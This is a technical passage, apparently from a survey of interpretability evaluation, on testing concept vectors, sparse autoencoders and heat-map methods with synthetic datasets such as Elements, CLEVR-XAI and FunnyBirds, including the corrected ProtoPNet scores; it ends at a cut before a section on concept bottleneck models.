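A convolutional layer's activations form a grid with several numbers at each position, and a CAV can be reshaped into the same grid. The spatial norm at a position is the length of the vector formed by the CAV's values there. If those values are 3 and 4, the spatial norm is 5, and if they are all zero, that part of the image contributes nothing to the TCAV score. Nicolson and colleagues prefer the length to the average because large positive and negative values can cancel in an average. The values 3 and −3 average to 0, but if the gradient at that position is (1, −1), they add 6 to the directional derivative.

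When objects with the concept could appear anywhere in the probe pictures, the spatial norms were even across the grid only when averaged over many CAVs. In the ImageNet network, single CAVs for stripes had uneven patterns that changed with the random images and cancelled out in the average, which is another reason to fit 30 CAVs instead of one.

The researchers then made probe sets with the striped objects only on the left or only on the right. The spatial norms were high on the matching side and close to zero elsewhere. This shows that the layer encodes the objects' positions, as expected in a convolutional network, but it doesn't alone show that position affects the prediction.

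To test the effect of position, the researchers trained a network on a version of Elements with additional classes that depend on it, such as "striped triangles on the left". For this class, the scores were high for stripes, triangle, stripes on the left and triangle on the left. The scores for stripes on the right and triangle on the right often did not differ significantly from those of random vectors, which is correct because a striped triangle on the right does not affect the class. The network is therefore not translation invariant for these concepts, meaning that its response to them depends on where they appear in the image.

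This is perhaps the most convincing of the Elements results. An accurate network must use position to identify these classes, so the researchers knew the effect existed and could check whether the vectors detected it. The ordinary class "striped triangles" can serve as a control, because its rule predicts no difference between left and right.

The method also gave different scores for left and right with both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. The differences were much smaller for the transformer, a result Nicolson and colleagues call preliminary.

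The researchers couldn't move the stripes in photographs, so they covered either the middle or the edges of each probe picture with grey. For some ImageNet classes, such as "anemone fish", at least one concept had a positive influence in one position and a negative influence in the other. The network may have learned where things usually appear in photographs of anemone fish, but the grey areas may also have affected the vectors. These two explanations are hard to separate using ImageNet alone.

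### What the researchers recommend

Nicolson and colleagues recommend fitting CAVs in several layers, checking whether related concepts have the expected similarities, considering whether a high score results from entanglement, and plotting the spatial norms. They review earlier work that used CAVs on medical images and well-known photograph collections, and list six papers that could have benefited from checking several layers, nine from checking entanglement and eight from checking position. They also demonstrate the checks on a melanoma example.

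The advice about layers is the least complete, since following it can reveal a conflict but not resolve it. Nicolson concedes in the thesis that the work doesn't explain which layer to use or how to combine the sensitivities of several layers into one for the model. The advice about entanglement is easier to act on, but similarities between vectors depend on both the probe images and the network. Where a generator is available, it would also be worth creating images that show the concept in combinations missing from the training set, refitting the vector, and checking whether the score persists.

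## Testing methods that discover concepts

Researchers can check directly whether a vector fitted to pictures of red objects responds to red, but concept discovery methods return vectors without names. If a method finds five vectors in a network's activations and the labelling rule uses five shapes, researchers have to decide which vector represents which shape before counting how many are correct. The count depends on how they match vectors to shapes, and lenient matching can make a poor method look good.

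### Fifteen shapes, five of which matter

*On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) uses pictures that contain up to 15 shapes. Each shape is present with probability 0.5, independently of the others, and has a random colour and position. A network has to predict 15 yes-or-no labels, which depend only on the first five shapes; the other ten are distractors. For example, one label is "yes" if shape 3 is present, another if shape 2 or shape 5 is, and another if exactly one of shapes 2 and 3 is.

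Yeh and colleagues compared five methods, each of which had to return five directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. K-means clusters image patches by their activations and uses the cluster centres. ACE also clusters patches, and here it formed 15 clusters and kept five, chosen by their TCAV scores. A variant, ACE-SP, used irregular regions of similar pixels instead of square patches. The fifth method, Yeh and colleagues' own, adjusts the directions until the labels can be recovered from them, while also pulling each direction towards its nearest patches and away from the other directions.

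Twenty graduate students then matched directions to shapes. For each direction, a student saw the ten closest patches and chose the shape that the patches most clearly shared. Each student judged two methods, and eight students judged each method. The first column of results shows how many of the five relevant shapes the students found on average.

| Method | Correct shapes, out of 5 | Answers that agreed with the most common one, out of 5 | Automated alignment |
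|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues' method | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.98 |
| PCA | 3.875 | 4.375 | 0.876 |
| K-means | 3.75 | 4.75 | 0.864 |
| ACE | 3.0 | 4.625 | 0.741 |
| ACE-SP | 2.75 | 4.75 | not reported |

The methods failed in different ways. ACE returned the same shape more than once, one PCA direction had two shapes in all ten patches, and one k-means direction showed something unrelated to the five shapes. The students agreed with one another nearly as often about ACE's directions as about the others, so agreement between people is weak evidence that a method has found what matters.

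The last column uses a classification test instead of the students. A direction's value for a picture is its largest dot product with any patch, and the test counts a given shape as present if this value is above a threshold. Yeh and colleagues pick the most accurate direction for each shape and average the five accuracies. Random guessing would give 0.5, because each shape is in half the pictures.

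The test allows one direction to be matched to several shapes. A direction that responds whenever shape 1 or shape 2 is present would be 75% accurate for shape 1, because it would be correct on the half of pictures that contain shape 1 and the quarter that contain neither. Its accuracy for shape 2 would be the same. ACE's score of 0.741 is therefore about what one would expect if each direction mixed two shapes.

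### Completeness

A set of concepts can look sensible and still lack something the network needs. Yeh and colleagues measure this with a completeness score:

completeness = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_network − A_chance).

Completeness is (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_network − A_chance), where A_network is the original network's accuracy and A_chance is the accuracy of random guessing. For A_concepts, a small network learns to rebuild the activations from only each picture's values for the discovered concepts. The rest of the original network then runs on the rebuilt activations, and A_concepts is the resulting accuracy. If the original network has 98% accuracy, the rebuilt activations give 86% and chance is 50%, completeness is 0.36/0.48 = 0.75.

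They illustrate the need for such a score with exclusive or, the rule that exactly one of two things must be present. Let z₂ and z₃ be 1 if shapes 2 and 3 are present and 0 if they are not. A network could compute the label as

z₂ + z₃ − 2z₂z₃.

The derivative with respect to z₂ is 1 − 2z₃, which is 1 for the half of the class's pictures that contain only shape 2 and −1 for the half that contain only shape 3. The TCAV score for shape 2 is therefore 0.5, as if the shape had no consistent effect. Yet shape 2 is indispensable, because shape 3 alone predicts the class no better than guessing. Completeness is 0 for shape 3 alone and 1 for both shapes together. TCAV can therefore miss an indispensable concept, though it won't necessarily do so, because a trained network may compute the rule in some other way.

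Completeness does not measure whether each direction stands for one concept. Two directions that each mix two shapes can be as complete as two that each represent one shape, just as the sum and difference of two numbers are enough to work out both numbers. Kumar and Ahuja's test of ConceptSHAP's measure showed that the small network that rebuilds the activations is another weak point.

Yeh and colleagues' method found all five shapes with all eight students, which is a strong result. But the same team made the dataset, the completeness score and the winning method, and trained the method to maximise that score. The exclusive-or labels may have put ACE at a disadvantage, because ACE selected its clusters by TCAV score. Every method was also set to return five directions, but nobody knows the right number for a network trained on photographs.

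### A second team's test of the shapes

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, regenerated the dataset to test BotCL, their classifier, which learns its own concepts during training. They matched concepts to shapes by location. A concept covers a shape if the region where the concept is active overlaps the shape, and an optimiser assigns concepts to the five shapes to maximise total coverage.

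Wang and colleagues also measured purity, which is high if a concept covers only one shape. With 15 concepts, k-means had a purity of 0.978, BotCL 0.744, ACE 0.221 and PCA 0.162. PCA therefore did far worse than k-means, although the students had judged it slightly better. With only five concepts, the purity of k-means fell to 0.724. BotCL scored highest on completeness, which here means how well a concept covers its shape and differs from Yeh and colleagues' measure of the same name. Wang and colleagues did not test Yeh and colleagues' method, so its perfect score still comes only from the original study.

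PCA's assumptions help explain its low purity. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which a method is guaranteed to recover the true concepts, apart from their order and scale. For PCA, the concepts must be uncorrelated, lie in perpendicular directions and have unequal variances. In the 15-shape dataset, all shapes have the same variance because each appears in half the pictures. For two shapes, z₁ and z₂, the covariance of the mixtures z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ is the variance of z₁ minus that of z₂, which is zero. The mixtures are therefore uncorrelated, like the shapes themselves, and if the network encodes both shapes equally strongly, nothing in PCA favours the shapes over the mixtures.

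Independent component analysis (ICA) does not require perpendicular directions or unequal variances, but the concepts must be statistically independent and at most one may follow a normal distribution. Leemann and colleagues propose a method for correlated concepts, disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA), which assumes that each concept changes different pixels. They compared the two methods on a network trained to classify pictures from 3D Shapes. Their score, from 0 to 1, is high if each direction predicts exactly one concept and each concept has one such direction. Without correlations, ICA scored 0.652 and DMA 0.369. When the floor and background colours were correlated, ICA dropped to 0.311 and DMA scored 0.392.

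The assumption that different concepts affect different pixels is plausible for a bird's beak and tail, but it fails for the colour and texture of a triangle in Elements, which change the same pixels. Leemann and colleagues tested DMA on drawings of a single bar that varied in colour, width and position. DMA could not recover these three concepts, as their theory predicts. A looser criterion, which allows the affected pixels to overlap under certain conditions, recovered them perfectly.

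### Matching vectors one to one

If researchers know the true directions, they can compare the discovered vectors with them directly, without using students or thresholds. The table gives invented cosine similarities between three discovered vectors and three true directions. The similarities are absolute values because a discovery method may return a vector or its opposite.

| | Stripes | Triangle | Red |
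|---|---|---|---|
| Vector A | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Vector B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Vector C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The simplest score averages the best vector's value for each concept, giving (0.7 + 0.6 + 0.9)/3 = 0.73, but it uses A twice and omits B. One-to-one matching assigns each vector a different concept. The best of the six possible assignments pairs A with triangle, B with stripes and C with red, for an average of (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.9)/3 = 0.70. Pairing A with stripes, its highest-scoring concept, would leave triangle for B and lower the average to 0.60.

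*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) defines the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) as the average for the best assignment, although the values averaged are cosine similarities, not correlations. With thousands of vectors, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment without trying every one. The MCC penalises useless vectors. If B were perpendicular to all three concepts, the simple score would stay at 0.73 but the MCC would drop to 0.53.

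### Sparse autoencoders and invented activations

Researchers now use the MCC mostly to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a popular tool for concept discovery. An SAE is a small network that learns to write another network's activations **a** as a sum of directions,

**a** ≈ f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + … + fₙ**d**ₙ,

in which all but a few of the numbers f are zero for any one input. Each pair of a number and a direction is a feature. There are usually many more features than activations, because networks are thought to store more concepts than they have activations. Training rewards an SAE for rebuilding the activations accurately from few features. The hope is that each feature will then correspond to one concept.

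A common way to judge an SAE is by explained variance, which is 1 if the SAE rebuilds the activations perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always predicting their average. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether a high explained variance means that the SAE has found the true directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation vector by adding up about 20 of them with random strengths, without using images or a network. The SAEs had exactly 3,200 features and were set to use about 20 at a time.

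When all directions were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance. One of them, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200 directions, where a direction counts as recovered if some feature's cosine similarity with it is above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%. TopK allows the same number of active features for every input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. In a more realistic version, where some directions were much more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

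An SAE can reconstruct well with the wrong directions because it has so many of them. In a further experiment on a language model, Korznikov and colleagues fixed an SAE's directions at random values and trained only the rest of the SAE. It still explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE of the same type. When they let the directions move slightly from their random starting points, it explained 79%.

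Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark is larger, with 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, and adds structure that real concepts probably have. Some directions tend to occur together, and others occur only when a more general one does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Here too, the SAEs that reconstructed best had poor MCCs. Matryoshka SAEs, which had the best features, reconstructed poorly.

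Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also used each feature as a detector for the direction it matched best and calculated the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R). P is the share of the feature's responses that are correct, and R is the share of the direction's occurrences that it catches. The best SAEs reached about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained on the correct labels averaged 0.974, but they were tested on the 4,096 most common directions, which may not be the ones the SAEs matched. The SAEs had only 4,096 features, too few to find every direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso intended this because they believe real networks also contain more concepts than an SAE has features.

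Both benchmarks are built on the assumption that concepts are directions and that activations are sums of those directions. SAEs rely on the same assumption, so failure on these benchmarks is strong evidence against them. Success would be weaker evidence in their favor, since a real network may represent some concepts differently.

### Known directions and known concepts

Researchers who create synthetic images control what is in the picture, but not the directions that represent it, as they would with synthetic activations. Training determines how the network represents each concept, if it does at all, so Elements has no true vector for red even though it contains red objects. A CAV could serve as an estimate, but it may be entangled with other concepts, so an MCC based on CAVs would partly measure errors in the CAVs themselves. Tests on images therefore have to match features to concepts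 by behaviour, for instance by whether a feature becomes active when the concept is present.

*Archetypal SAE* (2025) uses this approach on 12 sets of collages, each combining four objects, such as different kinds of gem. A trained vision model processes the collages, and an SAE learns from its activations. The test checks whether each kind of object has a feature that responds when the object is present. If one kind of gem has no such feature, the SAE may have missed it, or the vision model may not distinguish it from the others. Fitting a linear classifier to the vision model's activations would help show which explanation is right.

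The same paper uses one-to-one matching to compare SAEs with each other. The researchers repeatedly trained TopK SAEs on the activations of DINOv2, a large vision model, changing only the random starting point. The average similarity between matched directions, a measure of stability, was 0.54. Restricting each direction to stay close to mixtures of actual activations raised it to 0.93. Low stability is a bad sign because two very different sets of directions can't both be the true one, but high stability is weaker evidence, since a method that made the same mistake every time would also score 1.

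Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, tested their Spatial-SAE on both synthetic and real activations. Models such as DINOv2 divide an image into patches, and a standard SAE encodes each patch separately. Shuffling the patches would not change its training objective, so a feature for grass may miss some patches in the middle of a lawn. Spatial-SAE has one part that favours agreement between neighbouring patches and another for local detail.

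They first generated synthetic activations on a grid of 16 × 16 patches, with concepts that spread over neighbouring patches. In 300 comparisons for each of four types of SAE, the spatial version had the higher MCC in all comparisons for TopK and BatchTopK, 98.7% for JumpReLU and 85.7% for ReLU. Its reconstructions were worse in every comparison for all types except JumpReLU. These figures are shares of wins, so they don't show how large the improvement was. The synthetic data also had the kind of smoothness that the method looks for, although the researchers deliberately did not generate it from the method's exact assumptions.

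Nobody knows the true directions in DINOv2's activations on photographs, so the evaluation used object outlines that annotators had drawn in ADE20k. The score was the F1 of the best feature for each class divided by the F1 of a trained linear classifier. For TopK, this score rose from 57.5% to 65.4%, which shows that the features fit people's categories better, but not necessarily the model's.

### Features that share a concept

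One-to-one matching can also be too strict. Say 40 pictures show a striped belly, and an SAE has one feature that responds to 20 of them and another that responds to the other 20. Each feature responds only to striped bellies but misses half of them, so its F1 score is 2 × 1 × 0.5/1.5 = 0.67. If we count the concept as present whenever either feature responds, the score is 1. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) therefore matches each concept with up to three features, starting with the best one and adding another only if it improves the combined score. This gave better matches than single features on photographs of birds and of everyday scenes.

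The more features an SAE has, the more likely some are to match a concept by chance. Klotz and colleagues found that even untrained SAEs got higher matching scores as they grew, and they subtract the untrained score from the trained one.

A matched feature may still respond to something that merely accompanies the concept. To check this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one concept. For example, a bird's solid breast becomes spotted in one set, and an object such as an umbrella disappears in another. They took the bird concepts from SUB, a collection of generated bird pictures for testing concept bottleneck models. When a solid breast becomes spotted, the features matched to "spotted" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off. Each correct switch adds 1 to the pair's score and each switch in the wrong direction subtracts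 1, so a perfect score is 2. Untrained SAEs averaged close to 0.

The two tests sometimes gave different results. For TopK SAEs on the bird pictures, matching improved as the number of features grew from 128 to 2,048, but the score for edited pairs peaked early and then fell sharply. The larger SAEs apparently contained features that coincided with the annotations without responding to the concepts. The edits may not be perfect, although the researchers checked them with a classifier and by hand. The matching also relied on the annotations of CUB-200, so some features may seem to fail only because they were matched to the wrong concept.

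## Testing importance scores by removing parts

Researchers can check directly whether the scores in a heat map fall on the right object, because each score belongs to a pixel, whereas the features of a sparse autoencoder have no names. In an early test of this kind, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020, *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*) rendered 10,000 CLEVR scenes with three to ten objects each and had a trained network answer questions about them. For the question "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the ground truth for the heat map is a mask that covers the sphere's pixels.

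### What location leaves open

Arras and colleagues scored ten heat-map methods with two measures. Mass accuracy, which Clark and colleagues also used, is the share of the total importance that falls inside the mask. To compute rank accuracy, they took the N highest-scoring pixels, where N is the number of pixels in the mask, and measured the share that lay inside it. If the mask is a sphere covering 200 pixels and 150 of the 200 highest-scoring pixels are on the sphere, the rank accuracy is 0.75.

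The relevant object is clear for the 39,761 simple questions, which each concern a single object. Another 100,000 questions involve counting, comparisons or spatial relations. Arras and colleagues made several masks for these because the relevant objects can be defined in more than one way. For example, to count the small objects in a scene, a network must also process the large ones to exclude them.

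The scores also somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice. Most of the methods give each pixel three values, one per colour channel, and the researchers tried ten ways of combining them. They reported the best result for each method and measure, but someone explaining a photograph could not pick the best combination without already knowing the correct explanation.

As with the map for the striped triangle, even a perfect score does not show which property the network used. The mask for the cyan sphere is the same whether the question is about its shape, colour, size or material, and the evidence for all four lies in the same pixels. Changing the picture and measuring the change in output can provide more information.

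### Birds made of five parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduced a dataset of synthetic birds whose parts can be removed. Each bird has one of 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings, which differ in shape, colour or both. This gives 2,592 possible birds, of which the researchers picked 50 at random as classes. To make a picture, a program attaches a class's five parts to a neutral body, adds background objects, and varies the lighting and viewpoint. The dataset has 50,000 training pictures and 500 test pictures. A human expert classified 97.4% of the test pictures correctly.

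Researchers often remove an object from a photograph by covering its pixels, but the network may then react to the unfamiliar patch instead of the missing object. In FunnyBirds, the program instead renders the same bird again without a part such as its beak. Hesse and colleagues removed between zero and five random parts from each bird in half of the training pictures, so the network is also trained on birds with missing parts. An incomplete bird can fit several classes, and training treats all of them as equally correct. Hesse and colleagues also checked that accuracy falls to chance when all five parts are missing, which shows that the background doesn't reveal the class.

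The estimated importance of a part p is the drop in the output for the bird's class when the part disappears:

importance(p) = f(x) − f(x without p).

If the output is 9 for the complete bird and 6 without the beak, the beak's importance is 3. This number is an estimate of the model ground truth, but only for the beak as a whole. Removing a curved red beak can't show whether the network responded to its curve or its colour.

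### When parts don't act separately

A single score per part can fully describe how the parts affect the output only if each part contributes separately. Hesse and colleagues assume this for a simplified version of the model and acknowledge that it may not hold for the real one. They defend the simplification by arguing that most explanations also give each feature a separate score.

The assumption can fail with only two parts. Suppose the output is 4 if a bird has a tail or wings, or both, and 0 if it has neither. If the bird has both, removing either one changes nothing, as with two striped triangles in one picture. Both parts therefore get an estimated importance of 0, but removing both lowers the output by 4. Now suppose the output is 4 only if the bird has both parts. Removing either part then lowers the output by 4, so the two importances add up to 8, twice the actual output.

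Redundancy of the first kind is likely in FunnyBirds, because only 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations of parts are classes, and few of these classes differ in only one part. If one part is missing, another class fits the bird only if it matches the other four parts. With 50 randomly chosen classes, the remaining four parts should identify the bird in about 92% of single removals, from 86% for tails to 96% for eyes. The tail and wings alone should be enough to identify about 40% of the classes.

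Removing one part usually does not change the correct class, so the model is trained to output the same class with and without that part. The labelling rule therefore does not determine how much removing the beak should lower the output compared with removing the feet.

### Turning explanations into part scores

Explanations such as heat maps, sets of prototypes and binary masks must be in the same form to be compared. Hesse and colleagues convert them with two interface functions. One gives each part an importance score, and the other returns the parts that the explanation marks as important.

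For a heat map, a part's score is the sum of the pixel values within the part and a narrow margin around its edge. A part belongs to the important set if its score exceeds a share t of the map's total. If the tail scores 50 out of 100, the wings 30, the beak 15, the feet 4 and the eyes 1, a threshold of 10% selects the tail, wings and beak. The evaluation uses the value of t that best balances including relevant parts with excluding irrelevant ones, so the results reflect a well-chosen threshold.

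Some explanations don't provide the information the functions need. LIME, as used here, only marks pixels as important or unimportant, so it gives no importance scores for parts. Hesse and colleagues give LIME zero on the two checks that require such scores, which lowers its overall average to about 0.3, although it finds the relevant parts about as well as the better methods. They warn that comparisons between different types of explanation are not entirely fair.

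Summing pixel values may also favor large parts. In *SIC*, a paper about a classifier that compares pictures with stored training examples, Wolf, Kavak and colleagues (2025) suggest that scores may suffer because the sums aren't adjusted for a part's size. If an eye has 20 pixels with a value of 1 and a wing has 400 pixels with a value of 0.1, the sums are 20 and 40, so the wing outranks the eye. Dividing by size would reverse the order. But if a method's pixel values are meant to add up to the output, the sum is the part's contribution, and dividing it by size would be a mistake.

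### The checks and their formulas

Four of the checks use only the set of important parts, P. For example, suppose a bird can be identified either by its tail and wings or by its beak, feet and eyes, and an explanation marks the tail, wings and feet as important.

The controlled synthetic data check compares P with each set of parts Sᵢ that is sufficient to identify the class. Its score is the average over all correctly classified pictures of

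maxᵢ |P ∩ Sᵢ| / |Sᵢ|,

where the bars denote the number of parts in a set. The explanation covers 2/2 of one sufficient set and 1/3 of the other, so it scores 1. It would get the same score if the network had relied entirely on the beak, feet and eyes, because the check accepts whichever sufficient set fits the explanation best. It therefore tests agreement with the labelling rule more than faithfulness.

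The preservation and deletion checks involve the network:

- Preservation is the share of pictures for which the predicted class stays the same when only the parts in P remain.
- Deletion is the share for which the predicted class changes when the parts in P disappear.

Marking all five parts would be an easy way to pass these three checks, so distractibility penalises explanations that mark too much. Let U be the set of parts and background objects whose individual removal lowers the output by less than 5%. The score is

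1 − average of |P ∩ U| / |U|.

If U consists of the feet, the eyes and two background objects, the explanation has wrongly marked one of the four and scores 0.75. Overall completeness is the mean of distractibility and the average of the other three checks. If the explanation passes the preservation and deletion checks, its completeness is (1 + 0.75)/2 = 0.875.

These checks can conflict when parts are redundant. If the tail and the wings can each replace the other, removing either one hardly changes the output, so both belong to U. An explanation that marks them then loses points for distractibility, but one that leaves them out may fail the preservation check.

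Single deletion is the check for what Hesse and colleagues call correctness, their term for faithfulness. It compares the explanation's ranking of the five parts with the ranking by estimated importance, using the Spearman rank correlation ρ, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones:

SD = 1/2 + (average ρ)/2.

A score of 0.5 therefore means no correlation at all, which is easy to overlook beside checks where 0.5 means half right.

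Target sensitivity tests whether an explanation depends on the class it is meant to explain. For each bird, the researchers choose a class A that shares exactly two parts with it, say the beak and tail, and a class B that shares two others, say the wings and feet. They request an explanation of the output for each class. With PI_A for the summed importance of the two parts shared with A, and PI_B likewise for B, the score is the average of

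([PI_A(explanation of A) > PI_A(explanation of B)] + [PI_B(explanation of B) > PI_B(explanation of A)]) / 2,

where a bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if not. Random maps would score about 0.5. The check uses only birds for which removing the parts confirms that the network itself treats the two classes differently.

### Results for 24 combinations

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of a network and an explanation method. They applied six methods to each of VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), while the other methods work only with particular networks. The table shows a selection. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the picture, Input×Gradient multiplies each pixel by its gradient, and Grad-CAM makes a coarse map from a late layer. RISE covers random areas of the picture and records the network's output. BagNet is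 a network that classifies small patches separately and combines the results.

| Method and network | Completeness | Single deletion | Average ρ | Target sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, VGG16 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients, ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM, VGG16 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM, ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
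| Grad-CAM, ViT | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| RISE, ViT | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Input×Gradient, ViT | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.99 |

BagNet had the best overall average, 0.90. Hesse and colleagues suggest that heat maps suit BagNet because it processes different areas of the picture more independently, which matches the independence assumed in the importance estimates. Results for the same method varied a lot between networks. Grad-CAM, for example, distinguished well between classes on VGG16 but did no better than chance on the transformer.

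The methods all scored poorly on single deletion, with results from 0.51 to 0.79, or an average ρ between 0.02 and 0.58. This range excludes LIME, which has no score, and ProtoPNet, whose published score was wrong. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the methods may find the important areas without ranking them reliably, or that a heat map may be too simple a description of the network.

The check may also partly explain the low scores. Suppose removing the tail lowers the output by 5, the wings by 4, the beak by 0.2, the feet by 0.1 and the eyes by 0. An explanation that ranks the tail and wings correctly but reverses the other three has a ρ of 0.6 and scores 0.8, although the parts it misranks barely affect the output. That is higher than any published result. Redundancy can lower the score further. If the tail and wings can replace each other and the beak adds 1 to the output, only the beak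 has a non-zero estimated importance. A map that gives 2 to the tail, 2 to the wings, 1 to the beak and 0 to the rest is a reasonable description of this network, but its ρ is 0.

Small differences in score between methods are weak evidence that one is better. When Hesse and colleagues repeated the tests on networks from a second training run, the overall averages changed by at most 0.039, but scores on some individual checks for the transformer changed by more than 0.1.

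### Prototypes and the parts they match

The network ProtoPNet classifies a picture by comparing its patches with prototypes, which are patches from training pictures. Its explanations take the form "this part looks like that part". FunnyBirds records where each part is, so Hesse and colleagues could check whether the matched patches show the same part.

Of the 1,000 patches examined, only 510 touched the same part as the matching prototype. In 26.3% of cases the patch in the test picture touched no part, and 18.5% of the patches contained four or five parts. The figure of 510 overstates the agreement, because a patch that covers most of the bird will touch the same part as almost any prototype. A person who looks at a patch and its matching prototype would often fail to see what they have in common. This does not imply that ProtoPNet's output is wrong or that the similarities play no role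 in it.

A similar test examined counterfactual explanations, which identify the areas of one bird that would have to be swapped with areas of another to change the predicted class. For birds with the same viewpoint that differed in one part, an average of 1.65 swaps per pair involved areas that did not touch the same part, such as a patch near the eye and a patch of neck. For birds that differed in about four parts, the average was 2.75. These are counts, not shares of all swaps, so they don't give an error rate, but explaining a single changed part should not require any such swap.

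### The dispute over ProtoPNet's score

ProtoPNet also had by far the worst published score for single deletion, 0.24. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, blamed the interface function. Hesse and colleagues marked where a prototype had influence by filling a rectangular box in the image with a single value. The box only roughly summarizes ProtoPNet's similarity map, which shows how well each area of the image matches the prototype. In one example, the box covered nearly the whole bird, so parts such as the eyes received importance they did not have in the map.

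Opłatek and colleagues replaced the boxes with summed similarity maps and at first reported that the score rose from 0.24 to 0.73. They had reimplemented the test and trained their own networks because the original code was not yet public. When the code was released, they found an error in it that had distorted two of ProtoPNet's scores. They fixed it and repeated the comparison on the original network, and they ask readers to use the new figures.

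| Check | Boxes, original code | Boxes, corrected code | Similarity maps, corrected code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled synthetic data | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Preservation | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Deletion | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Distractibility | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Single deletion | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Target sensitivity | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

Opłatek and colleagues maintain that their conclusions still hold, and the scores do change in the same direction as before. But the correction accounts for 0.51 of the increase in single deletion, and the similarity maps account for only 0.08. The choice of interface function matters, but much less than it appeared to in the first version of the paper. Overall completeness barely changes, from 0.75 to 0.74.

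The correction also overturns the claim that ProtoPNet ranks parts unusually badly. Only three of the other published combinations score higher than ProtoPNet's 0.75 with boxes, and none score higher than ProtoPNet with similarity maps. Wolf and colleagues still list the old figure of 0.24 in their comparison.

A higher score doesn't prove that the similarity maps are the right choice. ProtoPNet uses only the highest value in each map to compute the class, so a sum over the map includes values that had no effect on the output. People who use ProtoPNet usually see the boxes, so testing whether the explanation they see is faithful means testing the boxes. The maps are better for testing whether the network's own similarities identify the important parts. The count of 510 matching patches may depend on this choice too, since larger boxes touch more parts.

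### Newer methods and other ways to remove a part

Methods published since 2023 have raised completeness scores more than single-deletion scores. Wolf and colleagues report that SIC scored 0.97 for completeness and 0.95 for target sensitivity, but 0.72 for single deletion. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), Myana, Jha and Wu tested six gradient-based methods on the three original networks. Their own method, a variant of Integrated Gradients that dampens irregular gradients, had the highest completeness score on every network, between 0.91 and 0.97. The best single-deletion scores among the six methods were 0.615 on ResNet-50, 0.709 on VGG16 and 0.780 on the transformer. The best methods from 2023 had already scored slightly higher on VGG16 and the transformer.

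A method that removes each part in turn and reports the drop in output would rank the parts perfectly, because Hesse and colleagues estimate importance the same way. In *DECAF*, Lei You (2026) tested a close variant that measures the size of the change regardless of its direction. This measure's rank correlation with the FunnyBirds estimates was 1.000 on VGG16, 0.983 on the transformer and 0.757 on ResNet-50, while RISE's correlations on the same models were 0.452, 0.576 and 0.115. The same experiment reproduced the published single-deletion scores for RISE to within 0.005.

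The evaluation also used two interventions that the methods had not used, to avoid rewarding methods for repeating the test. One fills in the part from the surrounding pixels, and the other covers it with background texture. The method that reports the size of the change when a part is removed had an average correlation of 0.913 when the test removed parts the same way, but 0.324 with these two replacements. RISE scored 0.302, Integrated Gradients 0.271 and Input×Gradient 0.019.

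DECAF, You's own method, scored 0.406. It starts with two copies of an uninformative image and gradually turns one into the complete bird and the other into the bird without the part. At each step it compares the network's outputs for the two images, and it credits the part with the differences that point in the same direction as the final difference. The extra steps raised the correlation from 0.277 to 0.475 on the transformer but lowered it from 0.306 to 0.293 on VGG16.

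The low correlations may come partly from the network's reaction to unfamiliar images, because the FunnyBirds training pictures include birds with missing parts but none with patched-over parts. They therefore don't show that the original FunnyBirds estimates are wrong. The dataset was designed to avoid this problem, and for a network trained this way, rendering the bird without its beak is the cleaner test. Still, a beak's importance score depends on what replaces the beak, so a score that holds for a missing beak may not hold for one hidden behind a leaf.

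## Testing concept bottleneck models

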